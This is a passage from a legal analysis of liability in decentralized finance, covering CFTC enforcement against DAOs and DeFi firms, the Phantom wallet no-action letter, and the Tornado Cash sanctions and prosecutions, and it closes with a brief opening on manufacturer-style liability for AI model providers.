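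The decision is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment, although Ian McGinley, the CFTC's director of enforcement, called it precedent-setting. In a default, the judge takes the plaintiff's properly pleaded allegations as true, and no defendant cross-examines witnesses or produces documents. Orrick declined to adopt the findings of fact that the CFTC had drafted. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other trial judges. The holding that a DAO can be an association deserves more weight than the rest, because four well-funded groups argued against it in two rounds of briefs. The holding about control was tested much less, because the DAO offered no evidence about who actually used the keys.

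### Whether token holders are personally liable

The judgment was against the DAO as a group, so it left open whether an individual token holder has to pay. The most direct ruling on that question came from a private lawsuit over the same protocol. In November 2021, thieves used a phishing message to get a bZx developer's keys and took about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership and that its token holders were partners.

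In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, decided in March 2023, Judge Larry Burns of the federal court in San Diego allowed that claim to go forward. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Burns thought the users had alleged enough to meet this test. Token holders could vote on how to spend the treasury and could divide its assets among themselves, much as shareholders receive dividends. The remaining defendants included the two founders and two investment firms alleged to have held tokens.

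Partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts. Someone who held $100 of tokens could in principle owe the whole $55 million, and would then have to seek contribution from the other holders, many of them anonymous. Burns decided only that the case could proceed, and did not find that anyone was a partner or had been careless. In 2024 another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, took a similar approach to Lido, a service for staking ether. He kept three investment firms in the case as alleged partners and dismissed a fourth because the plaintiff had not alleged that it took a meaningful part in running the business. On that reasoning, holding a token does not by itself make someone a partner.

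The CFTC also based liability on participation, counting only holders who had voted as members of the DAO. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to this definition. Mersinger (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, recalled that she had opposed the Ooki DAO case because the agency had adopted what she considered a flawed account of who is liable for a DAO's violations, without first consulting anyone outside the agency. Under the CFTC's definition, a holder who votes once on a question unrelated to futures becomes a member, as does one who votes for the DAO to obey the law, but a large holder who profits without ever voting does not. A cautious person would respond by not voting, which would leave even more power with the few who already have most of it.

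### Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx

The Ooki DAO had started as an ordinary company. In September 2023 the CFTC brought cases against three businesses whose protocols had been on a blockchain from the start, and all three settled.

| Company | Product | Who created the product | Violations the CFTC found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opyn | A token that followed the square of ether's price | Opyn | Leveraged retail trades off a registered exchange; running an unregistered trading facility; acting as an unregistered broker; no customer identification | $250,000 |
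| Deridex | Perpetual contracts, which are leveraged bets on a price with no expiry date | Deridex | The same four | $100,000 |
| ZeroEx | Tokens with about double the exposure to bitcoin or ether | An unaffiliated third party | Leveraged retail trades off a registered exchange | $200,000 |

Regulators worry about leverage that a customer may not notice, and Opyn's token is an example. It tracked an index based on the square of a price, which quadruples when the price doubles and loses three quarters of its value when the price halves. Opyn tried to exclude Americans by blocking American internet addresses, but the CFTC found this insufficient. Deridex made no attempt to exclude them, yet it paid a smaller penalty. The CFTC reduced both penalties for cooperation, so the amounts are a poor guide to how seriously it took each case.

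The Opyn and Deridex cases are straightforward on the view that whoever runs the service should answer, because both companies designed, deployed and advertised the unlawful products themselves. The ZeroEx case is harder. ZeroEx built the 0x Protocol and ran Matcha, a website where people could trade thousands of pairs of coins. Almost all of this was spot trading, which is lawful and outside the CFTC's registration rules. The CFTC's case concerned a few tokens that someone else had issued.

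Such a token has leverage built in. Suppose a buyer pays $100. The token's smart contracts buy ether, pledge it on a lending service, borrow against it and buy more ether, until the token holds $200 of ether and owes $100. If ether rises by 10%, the holding is worth $220 and the buyer's share is $120, a gain of 20%. If ether falls by 10%, the buyer has $80 left. Mersinger pointed out that third parties had designed these contracts and owned the lending services and exchanges where the borrowing took place. ZeroEx did not lend to anyone. For a trader, buying the token on Matcha was just like buying any other.

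The CFTC nevertheless treated the sale of these tokens through Matcha as an unlawful offer by ZeroEx. Its reasoning resembles the rule that a shop cannot sell a banned product even if another firm made it. The comparison fits Matcha fairly well, since ZeroEx ran the site and could decide what appeared there, but it fits the 0x Protocol badly, because anyone can offer tokens through a protocol. The CFTC described ZeroEx as having developed and deployed both, and never had to say whether the protocol alone would have been enough to make ZeroEx liable.

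### Mersinger's dissent

Mersinger objected mainly to the CFTC's use of enforcement where it should have written rules. The agency's strategic plan for 2022 to 2026 had promised to consult the industry about decentralized finance, but its spring 2023 regulatory agenda contained no rulemaking on it. She noted that the orders did not indicate that anyone had stolen customers' money or that any trader had been a victim. Two of the protocols were already running when the CFTC announced the Ooki DAO case, so their developers could not have learned from it before launching them.

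She also doubted that the companies could have complied even if they had wanted to. A registered exchange has to meet core principles written by Congress, and the rules for brokers assume that a central firm takes the orders and holds the money. The CFTC had told Opyn and Deridex that they should have registered as both an exchange and a broker, but a few months earlier its staff had asked the public whether one group should own both, because of possible conflicts of interest.

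This is a serious complaint, because if no protocol can register, an order to register is in effect an order to leave the country, and the agency ought to say so openly. But it does not show that the orders were legally wrong, since Congress may have meant to keep leveraged products away from ordinary customers when they cannot come with the usual protections. Her description of the three protocols as decentralized in conception and operation is also too generous to Deridex, whose operator could change the code and suspend users.

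The most lasting part of her dissent is a group of three questions about ZeroEx.

She asked whether a developer should be liable when someone uses a protocol made for lawful purposes to break the law. In ZeroEx's case the CFTC's answer was yes, at least for a company that also runs the website where people buy the unlawful product. The orders don't settle whether a developer who publishes a protocol and runs nothing is liable. Such developers have reason to worry, though, because the CFTC counted Opyn's deployment of its protocol, along with its soliciting of deposits, among the acts that made it an unregistered broker.

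She asked whether the unlawful use has to come soon after the deployment, or whether a developer is liable forever. The question hardly arises for a website, because the operator offers its products afresh every day and can remove one at any time. It is acute for an immutable contract, because a developer who deployed one in 2020 and then changed careers can do nothing about a trade in 2026. The Act forbids people to "conduct" a business in unlawful trades, which suggests present activity, and a court could rely on that word to protect the developer. No court had done so in a CFTC case when she wrote.

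Finally, she asked whether a developer should be liable only if unlawful use reaches some minimum. When a site lists thousands of pairs, some will probably be unlawful, and a company that has to catch every one may list only a handful. A threshold would help, but a percentage would be a bad way to set it. A 1% threshold would allow $100 million of unlawful trades on a site that trades $10 billion, which could be far more than a small site's total volume.

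### Uniswap Labs

A year later the CFTC repeated the ZeroEx theory against a larger company without answering any of these questions. On 4 September 2024 it settled with Uniswap Labs for $175,000. The tokens people could trade on the company's website included a limited number, issued by third parties, that gave about two-to-one exposure to bitcoin or ether.

Uniswap Labs had by then won the first round of *Risley*, and it went on to win the rest. The outcomes are compatible because the CFTC had to prove only that a product was unlawful and that a business had offered it. It did not need to prove a fraud, a loss or a guilty state of mind, whereas the buyers in *Risley* were suing over other people's fraud. Labs had also removed a number of tokens from its website in 2021, so it could not easily claim that it was unable to keep leveraged tokens off the site.

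Mersinger dissented again, complaining that the case combined a small penalty with legal theories that no court had tested and sweeping remarks about an industry. Her complaint is fair, because a $175,000 penalty costs a company much less than a trial. Firms in this position have little reason to fight, and the agency extends its theory about tokens issued by strangers from one settlement to the next without a judge examining it. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so ZeroEx and Uniswap Labs show what the CFTC thought in 2023 and 2024 but are not authority for what the Act means.

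### The Phantom letter

The CFTC has since changed its approach. Its chairman, Michael Selig, says he wants to end "regulation by enforcement". The clearest sign of this so far concerns Phantom, which makes one of the most popular non-custodial crypto wallets. Phantom wanted to let users trade futures, perpetual contracts and event contracts (bets on whether something will happen) in the wallet, by sending their orders to registered exchanges and brokers. The law requires anyone who solicits or accepts such orders for profit to register as an introducing broker, a broker that passes customers to another firm.

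On 17 March 2026 the staff of the CFTC's Market Participants Division told Phantom, a crypto wallet provider, that they would not recommend enforcement if it connected users with its trading partners without registering. Phantom would never hold users' assets, tell them to buy or sell, or choose how to route their orders. Earlier letters to software vendors rested on similar facts, but Jenner & Block's *CFTC No-Action Letter for Self-Custodial Crypto Wallet Reflects Shift in Regulatory Approach* lists limits in them that Phantom could not meet. Those vendors could serve only customers who already had a relationship with a registered firm, and could not charge by the transaction. Phantom may introduce new customers to its partners, take a share of the partners' revenue and charge users a fee on each trade.

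In return the staff set ten conditions, which Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026) sets out:

1. Phantom and each partner sign an undertaking to be jointly and severally liable for any violation connected with the service, accept the CFTC's jurisdiction, and file the undertaking with the staff.
2. Phantom tells users about its relationship with its partners, including fees and conflicts of interest, and users acknowledge this.
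3. Phantom gives users a statement of the risks of trading, unless the partner has already done so.
4. Each user opens an account with the partner and can reach the partner without going through Phantom.
5. Phantom adopts and enforces policies for following the rules on marketing and public statements as if it were a registered introducing broker.
6. Phantom runs no advertisement that a registered introducing broker would have to submit for approval in advance.
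7. Phantom, its principals and the people who solicit users have no record, such as certain criminal convictions, that would disqualify them from registering, and Phantom promptly reports any change.
8. Phantom tells the staff if it becomes insolvent or enters bankruptcy.
9. Phantom keeps records of its compliance and of its business in regulated products.
10. Phantom files a notice in which it agrees to the conditions and accepts the CFTC's jurisdiction over related enforcement.

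Jenner & Block describe this as a bargain in which Phantom avoids registration by behaving, in the main respects, as if it had registered. Under the undertaking on liability, a registered exchange or broker may have to pay for Phantom's violations, so it has a reason to check what Phantom is doing, and the CFTC always has a supervised firm to pursue. The regulator required the parties to agree on this division of liability in advance, whereas in a lawsuit a court would decide it after the harm.

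The relief is narrow. A no-action letter is a staff statement about one set of facts, not a rule or a formal approval, as TradeInformer's *CFTC gives Phantom wallet no-action relief on introducing broker registration* explains. Another wallet company has to ask for its own. Valdez, Yatter and colleagues (2026), in *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets*, point out that the relief also does not cover access to decentralized protocols. This excludes a website like Matcha, which connects users to contracts with no registered firm on the other side. Matcha also could not satisfy the condition on joint liability, because it has no registered partner to sign. On 13 April 2026, SEC staff took a parallel step by describing conditions under which a website or app that helps people prepare trades in crypto securities from their own wallets need not register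 as a broker. Fenwick's *Wallet to Wall Street* covers both the CFTC relief and the SEC staff's conditions.

### The promised rule

Shortly before the Phantom announcement, Selig had directed the staff to give guidance on when developers of non-custodial software must register, according to Willkie's *CFTC Chair's Speech Hints at Innovation-Friendly Policies* (2026). In May 2026, at a conference in Miami, he said that the agency would write a formal rule, which would be more durable than a staff letter. Mahasenan (2026), in *CFTC Moves to Protect Crypto Software Developers*, reported that the rule would clarify that developers need not register as brokers if they control neither users' funds nor their trading decisions. That would resolve much of what Mersinger had asked about in 2023 and make control the central test in the CFTC's approach.

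In June the agency asked the public which of its rules burden blockchain companies unnecessarily. The Solana Policy Institute, an industry group, asked the agency to declare that non-custodial wallets and front ends do not have to register as introducing brokers. Law360's *Crypto Firms Urge CFTC To Tailor Rules, CME Urges Caution* reports that some established financial firms, including CME, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, urged the agency to be cautious about loosening its rules for newcomers. These firms have a commercial interest in keeping competitors under the same rules.

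After the Clarity Act failed in the Senate, the CFTC turned first to leveraged retail crypto trades. On 5 October 2026 it published an advance notice about them, an early step before a proposed rule. WilmerHale's *CFTC Seeks Input on Crypto Asset Regulatory Framework* (2026) describes two planned sets of rules, one to decide which trades the agency regulates and one for the markets where they take place. The rules would interpret the provision that the CFTC applied to the Ooki DAO, ZeroEx and Uniswap Labs, but the notice contains no rule text.

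Two of the agency's preliminary views bear on those cases. An exchange that offers leverage in its terms could fall under the rules even when a customer pays in full, which would widen the agency's reach. But a buyer who receives the private keys to the coins may have taken actual delivery, and trades that end in delivery within 28 days are largely exempt. Someone who bought a leveraged token on Matcha received it in a wallet that only they controlled, so the rules will have to settle whether delivery of the token is enough or the buyer must receive the ether behind it. The order against ZeroEx makes sense only if the buyer must receive the ether.

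On 3 December 2026 the CFTC published a proposed rule on protecting and identifying retail customers in derivatives markets generally. The CFTC does not appear to have proposed the rule on software developers that Selig announced in May. Phantom's letter remains in effect until the agency issues a rule or guidance on how broker registration applies to software providers. Companies that offer access to decentralized protocols still have only the settlements of 2023 and 2024 to go by.

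## The Tornado Cash cases and the line between writing code and running a service

The companies that settled with the CFTC each paid $250,000 or less, but Roman Storm, who helped create the privacy tool Tornado Cash, faces up to five years in prison on one conviction and up to 40 more if he is convicted at a retrial on two other charges. His lawyers describe him as a programmer who published software and then gave up all control over it, while prosecutors describe him as a businessman who moved money for hackers. Both accounts have some basis in fact because the founders controlled only some parts of Tornado Cash.

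### How the mixer worked

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who learns who owns an address can see everything it has received and paid. A mixer hides the link between the address money leaves and the address where it ends up. Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other contributors put Tornado Cash's first contracts on Ethereum in 2019. Judge Don Willett described how the contracts work in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an appeal over the American sanctions on the mixer.

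A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool that accepts only that amount. The user gets a secret, in effect a password, that lets whoever holds it withdraw 100 ether to any address. The pool checks a mathematical proof that the person withdrawing knows the secret for one of the deposits, but the proof does not reveal which one. The amount does not reveal it either, because every deposit in the pool is the same size. If five people have deposited and someone withdraws, an observer with no other information has a one in five chance of guessing who it was. With a thousand depositors, the chance is one in a thousand. Honest users therefore help hide thieves, whether they mean to or not, and thieves' deposits help hide honest users.

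Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and a new address has no ether to pay it with. If the user sends some from the old address, the two addresses are linked again. Tornado Cash therefore used relayers, third parties who submit the withdrawal, pay the network's fee, and deduct that amount and a fee of their own from the money withdrawn. In Willett's simplified example, a network fee of 1 ether and a relayer's fee of 2 leave the user with 97 of the original 100. The relayer never has custody of the money, because the pool will send it only where the user has directed.

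The founders also issued a token, TORN, whose holders could vote as a DAO on new projects and optional features. Relayers had to lock up TORN to join an official registry. For most transactions they handled, the registry contract charged them a fee and paid it to the TORN holders who had locked up their tokens to vote, which most holders never did.

| Part | What it did | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
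| Pool contracts | Took deposits and paid them out | The founders until 2020; nobody afterwards |
| Website | Let people use the pools without technical skill | The founders, according to prosecutors |
| Command-line program | Let skilled users reach the pools without the website | Each user, on their own computer |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals for a fee | Independent operators, listed in a registry contract that could still be changed |
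| TORN and the voting contract | Decided on new projects and optional features | Holders who locked up their tokens |

At first, the founders could change the code of the pools. In 2020 they held what they called a trusted setup ceremony, with more than 1,100 participants, and permanently gave up that power. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable, so the founders could no longer refuse a deposit, freeze stolen money or switch the pools off. Storm's defence relies heavily on this date because the biggest theft in his case happened two years later.

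### The sanctions and *Van Loon*

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the Tornado Cash website, 37 of its contracts and a donation address on its sanctions list, which bars Americans from dealing with anything listed. CoinGeek reports that OFAC accused Tornado Cash of laundering more than $7 billion, including $455 million believed to have been stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation already under sanctions. The $7 billion seems to be close to the total that had passed through the mixer, since prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at a little over $1 billion. In November 2022 OFAC replaced the listing with a longer one that defined Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

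Six users sued. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort, fearing that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift. Another, Kevin Vitale, began using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address. A federal judge in Texas ruled against the six, and they appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In November 2024 Willett and two other judges decided the case solely on the meaning of "property". They reasoned that something is property only if someone can own it, and that an owner can normally keep other people from using it. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

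The Treasury answered that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The trial judge had accepted that a pool was a standing offer to the public, like a vending machine. Willett disagreed because a contract needs a second party. A vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, he reasoned, but nobody could shut down the pools. He also concluded that the pools were not services, because a service involves human effort and the pools were tools used in providing one. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, but the fees came from the relayer registry, a separate contract that could still be changed.

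The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025 but kept those on Semenov, whom it had listed by name in 2023. In April, the Texas court barred the Treasury from enforcing the old Tornado Cash designation.

Developers welcomed *Van Loon*, but its protection is narrow. The judges held that the government cannot blacklist an ownerless program under a statute about property. They did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity the government could sanction, and their reasoning leaves room for sanctions on contracts that somebody can still change. They also did not address whether the people who built the pools had committed a crime. Regulators should worry that the reasoning gives developers an incentive to give up control irrevocably, since doing so puts a program beyond this kind of sanction. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left them to Congress.

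### The trial of Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 and continued the case after the sanctions ended. They told the court that the validity of the Tornado Cash sanctions made no difference, because Storm was accused of dealing with the Lazarus Group, which was sanctioned separately. Judge Failla, who was also hearing *Risley*, granted a defence request to keep the 2022 sanctions out of the trial, which began in July 2025.

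The verdict form of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) listed three counts of conspiracy. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so the government had to prove that Storm agreed with at least one other person, who could be a co-founder.

| Conspiracy charged | What the government had to prove, in outline | Maximum sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | An agreement to carry out transactions in money he knew to be criminal, knowing that they were designed to hide where it came from | 20 years | None |
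| Operating an unlicensed money transmitting business | An agreement to run a business that transmitted money he knew came from a crime, or that was meant to support one | 5 years | Guilty |
| Violating the sanctions law | A wilful agreement to deal with a sanctioned party, the Lazarus Group | 20 years | None |

The government's biggest problem was that the founders had lost control over the pools, so prosecutors defined the business more broadly. In a pretrial filing reported by The Rage, a news site about financial surveillance, they argued that the pools were one part of a service that also included the website, the founders' conduct and the network of relayers. According to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the founders built the core features, paid for the infrastructure and promoted the service.

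Much of the evidence about control concerned the website. In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million from the Ronin network, which served the online game Axie Infinity, and Tornado Cash then began blocking sanctioned addresses on its website. Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case* reports that Philip Werlau, an investigator, testified that the founders had added no such block for deposits through the command-line program. He compared this to closing one of a building's two doors. He also said that they could have kept a private register of users, with names and passwords.

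Storm's lawyers replied that the possibility of a different design did not make the actual one illegal. They pointed to his efforts at protection, which included work on blocking users by location, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors also called Justin Bram, a former signer of a shared wallet that needed several people's approval. Bram earned 100 TORN a month and belonged to the signers' group chat. The Rage reports that the government used his testimony to argue that Storm had influence over the protocol.

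Werlau's image of two doors supports both sides. It shows that the founders closed only the door used by people without technical skill, and the Lazarus Group could probably have managed without it. After 2020, the founders could not have closed the other door, direct access to the pools. But they could have stopped running and promoting the website, which would have cut off many ordinary customers and, with them, some of the cover that thieves relied on.

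Prosecutors said that the founders cashed out more than $12 million. Shahid (2025) reports that a tax investigator traced $8 million that Storm had moved through the exchange Binance, with $2.6 million going to each co-founder. The defence replied that this money came from selling the TORN token. According to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash trial is now in the jury's hands*, Storm's lawyer told jurors that the developers charged no fees and took no cut of what hackers laundered, and that the token fell in value when the crimes became public.

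Prosecutors could answer by pointing to the vote that set up the relayer registry, which gave TORN a new use. The Rage reports that the token's price rose by 123% in the period the government examined, while the other tokens in its chart fell. Because the vote gave TORN holders a share of relayers' fees, this rise makes it hard to treat the token as unconnected with the service. It does not prove that Storm wanted hackers as customers, and the fall in the token's price suggests that hackers hurt the business.

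Knowledge was the strongest part of the government's case. The FBI publicly attributed the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group, and the founders kept running the service while hundreds of millions of dollars of the stolen money passed through the pools. Failla also let jurors see emails from people asking Storm to help find money that had gone into Tornado Cash. He could not have returned it, but the emails made it hard for him to claim that he had never heard of thieves using the mixer. Prosecutors also showed images of a washing machine that appeared on shirts, which the defence called a joke.

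Some of the prosecution's evidence was poor. In *The Tornado Cash case*, White describes misattributed chat messages and questionable testimony from a victim. Prosecutors attributed a message about cashing out $600 million to Pertsev, but it was a reporter's question that he had forwarded.

On 6 August 2025, after nearly a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm only of the transmitting conspiracy and could not agree on the other two counts. Juries do not give reasons, but the split makes sense. The transmitting charge required proof that Storm knowingly ran a business that moved criminal money. The laundering charge also required proof that he knew the transactions were designed to conceal that money, and a juror could believe that he built the mixer for people who wanted privacy and tolerated its use by criminals. On the sanctions charge, a juror could give him some credit for the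 block on the website.

### Can someone who never holds money transmit it?

The one conviction raises the legal question of whether someone can be a money transmitter without holding customers' money, which the jury's findings do not settle. An ordinary money transmitter, such as a shop that wires cash abroad, takes a customer's money and pays it out to somebody else. After 2020, neither the founders nor the relayers held customers' money.

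Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden argued in a 2024 letter to the attorney general, *Lummis Wyden Letter on Non Custodial Crypto Asset Software*, that money transmission requires direct receipt and control of assets. Without that limit, they wrote, the law could cover internet providers and postal carriers, which carry payment messages. Biber and Moon (2025), in *Paradigm Files Amicus Brief Supporting Roman Storm*, cite the Treasury's position since 2014 that developers who publish software are not money transmitters. Their firm, Paradigm, invests in crypto companies and so has an interest in the answer. The 2019 guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that registers money transmitters, also depended on whether a service controlled the money.

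Prosecutors relied on section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which defines money transmitting as transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and does not mention control. They argued in 2024 that something can be transferred without anyone controlling it, as a frying pan transfers heat from a stove to food. Before the trial, Failla agreed that "a control requirement is not in the statute" and declined to add one. According to L33tz's *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*, the government later argued that, whatever users' wallets do when they deposit, Tornado Cash alone carries out the withdrawals.

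The prosecution of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, revealed that senior FinCEN employees had told the office that charged Storm that a mixer without custody of its users' coins was probably not acting as a money transmitter. Storm's jury did not hear this, because Failla barred him from raising FinCEN at all once the government dropped the accusation that he should have registered with it.

That change left a charge that looks odd. Section 1960 treats a money transmitting business as unlicensed if it lacks a required state licence, has not registered with FinCEN, or otherwise moves money that the defendant knows to be criminal. After the government gave up the registration theory in 2025, Storm was accused only of knowingly moving criminal money, though nobody still claimed that his business needed a licence. He argued that the third condition applies only to businesses that have registered.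 Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center asked how Storm could be unlicensed if no agency licensed what he did. The government answered that, on Storm's reading, a business could move unlimited criminal money as long as it also failed to register. Before the trial, Failla told prosecutors that they were "walking a really fine line".

The government has the stronger argument on the statute's wording, because the branches are joined with "or". Its reading also partly answers the senators' worry about postal carriers, since the branch it used covers only people who know that the money is criminal. But liability then depends on knowledge instead of custody. Anyone who runs a popular tool for moving money will sooner or later hear about a theft, and if one email is enough to establish knowledge, software developers will lose their exemption as soon as a victim writes to them. The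 government did not have to address this problem at trial because its evidence went far beyond one email.

Storm also argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing him for not writing different software. Prosecutors, citing *Corley*, replied that the case was about what the code did. They described the business as including the website and the relayers as well as the published code.

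### The acquittal motion and the retrial

On 30 September 2025 Storm asked Failla to acquit him on every count, including the two on which the jury had deadlocked. On such a motion the judge decides whether any reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, read in the government's favour, without reweighing the testimony. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) gives the motion's core argument, that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. The group supports Storm, but it also reports Failla's comment that the verdict's "stability" was "very much in play".

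On 9 March 2026, before she had ruled, the government told her that it wanted to retry the laundering and sanctions counts. A month later, as Inner City Press (2026) reports, it had to address *Cox v. Sony*, a new Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Prosecutors wrote that Storm's conduct bore no resemblance to the provider's.

Failla heard the motion on 9 April 2026 and gave no sign that she would decide soon, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor at the hearing seemed to imply that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal money in Tornado Cash might also be liable. Every user's money mixes with everyone else's, so that rule would cover Almeida's gift to Ukraine. The statute would not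 support holding him liable without proof that he knew about the criminal money, and the prosecutor's remark was not part of the charges.

Failla first set the retrial for 26 October 2026, provided the motion did not end the case. On 25 August she moved it to 26 April 2027 because she had not ruled on the motion, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported. She does not appear to have ruled since. If she acquits Storm on all counts, there will be no retrial unless the government appeals and wins. If she denies the motion, he will face a second jury and, whatever its verdict, a sentence on the transmitting count, which he can appeal.

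### The Justice Department's statements on developers

In April 2025, a few months before the trial, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate crypto. His memo said that the department would no longer pursue mixers for what their users did. According to Alston & Bird (2025), it also stopped prosecutors from charging a failure to register as a money transmitter unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. This limit expressly excluded the branch of section 1960 about knowingly moving criminal money, which the jury later applied to Storm.

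Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's criminal division, went further in a speech two weeks after the verdict. According to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*, he said developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should not be held responsible when other people misuse them. He left open charging people who knowingly move criminal money, but promised that the department would approve no new charges of that kind where the software was truly decentralized, only automated transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of users' assets.

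Prosecutors asked to retry Storm seven months later. The request fits the wording of both statements, which leave prosecutors free to charge people with criminal intent, and the two remaining counts require such intent. Galeotti's promise also covered only new charges. The request fits the stated purpose less well. If the department means to stop prosecuting mixers for what their users do, it needs to explain clearly what Storm did beyond running a mixer that he knew criminals used. Prosecutors believe the website, the relayer registry and the token provide that explanation. But the main dispute at the trial was whether Tornado Cash is "truly decentralized", and the pools alone plainly are. Developers can infer from the policy that it protects someone who publishes a contract and leaves it alone, but they cannot tell how far they could go in running a website before losing that protection.

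The policy also does not bind later officials, which is why Storm's supporters prefer legislation. The Clarity Act would have protected non-controlling developers while keeping it a crime to knowingly move criminal money. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* mentions a narrower bipartisan bill, introduced in February 2026, that would protect developers from criminal prosecution.

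### Alexey Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

The Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after OFAC's 2022 announcement. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

The Dutch judges reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Willett about the same immutable contracts. They held that the makers of Tornado Cash were responsible for how it worked because it did exactly what they had designed it to do. The judges rejected the idea that it was a neutral tool abused by criminals, because it combined very strong concealment with no means of identifying users or checking where money came from. They said the founders should have built in a way to act against abuse if they wanted one. Under Dutch law, a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result acts intentionally, and the court found that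 Pertsev had at least done that.

This reasoning answers a weakness in the American defence, which is that someone who throws away the keys has chosen to be helpless. In 2020 the founders could also foresee that thieves would want a mixer. But the reasoning is hard to confine to mixers. An app that encrypts messages so that its maker cannot read them also works as designed when criminals use it, and its maker also knows that some do. The court relied on how well the tool suited hiding money and how little its makers had done to discourage this, so a tool with obvious everyday uses and some safeguards would be in a better position. American prosecutors have so far avoided the problem by charging people with running a business instead of designing a program.

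Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention under electronic monitoring to prepare his case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin mixing app, shows what a case looks like when the operators keep more control. Like Tornado Cash, it never held its users' coins, but its founders ran a central server that coordinated each round of mixing, and they collected fees for it. They could have stopped the mixing by turning off the server. The founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal money, and in November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Their pleas left untested whether a service that never holds users' coins can be a money transmitter, and FinCEN's private doubts about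 that came up in this case.

Bitcoin Fog was a custodial mixer, meaning customers sent it their bitcoin and it sent them other people's. Convicting Roman Sterlingov of running it therefore required no new theory of money transmission. He argued that prosecutors had the wrong man. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports.

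Tornado Cash is the hardest of the three mixer cases for the government, because its central part would have kept working even if the founders had done nothing.

### One judge, two outcomes

Failla dismissed the suit against Uniswap in *Risley* but sent Storm to trial. In both cases the defendants had written immutable contracts, a website gave access to them, and anonymous criminals used them. She had to take the accusations as true at the early stage of each case, so the different results do not come from her believing one side more than the other.

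The buyers who sued Uniswap had to show that it actually knew about someone else's fraud and substantially helped it. The charge on which the jury convicted Storm instead applies to a defendant whose own business moved money that he knew to be criminal. Prosecutors do not have to show that he helped with the theft, which was over before the money arrived.

The defendants also learned of the wrongdoing at different times. Uniswap's buyers complained after they had lost their money. The FBI named the Lazarus Group while the Ronin money was still going into Tornado Cash's pools, so the Tornado Cash defendants kept running the business with knowledge of a particular crime.

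Tornado Cash's commercial aims also counted against Storm. Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder* reports that Failla, in refusing to dismiss his case in 2024, said Tornado Cash was "not an altruistic venture". She also noted that the founders had raised about $900,000 from a venture capital fund that expected a return. This is a weaker distinction than the others, because Uniswap Labs also had venture investors and the Tornado Cash founders took no fee from the pools.

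Someone who buys a token on Uniswap that turns out to be worthless is harmed by what the issuer did, whereas a thief who withdraws clean ether from Tornado Cash receives exactly the service that the mixer provides to honest users. The payment app that Failla compared to Uniswap does not make a drug deal harder to trace. A mixer makes every payment harder to trace, which makes it easier for jurors to believe that its operators meant to help criminals, and harder for an operator who only wanted privacy to prove it.

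These differences make the two outcomes consistent, but they do not answer Storm's main argument. In *Risley*, Failla held that creating an environment where fraud could exist is not the same as helping it. Storm argues much the same about laundering in his motion for acquittal. To deny the motion without contradicting herself, she would have to identify something he did, besides building the mixer and knowing who used it, that could lead a jury to infer he had agreed to take part.

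## The view that the model provider should answer as a manufacturer does

Lawyers for people harmed by chatbots want courts to hold the firms that train AI models liable as manufacturers, even when another business built the chatbot. Under that rule, a driver hurt by faulty brakes does not have to prove that anyone at the car company knew about the fault. Prosecutors, by contrast, had to prove what Roman Storm knew about the money in his crypto mixer.

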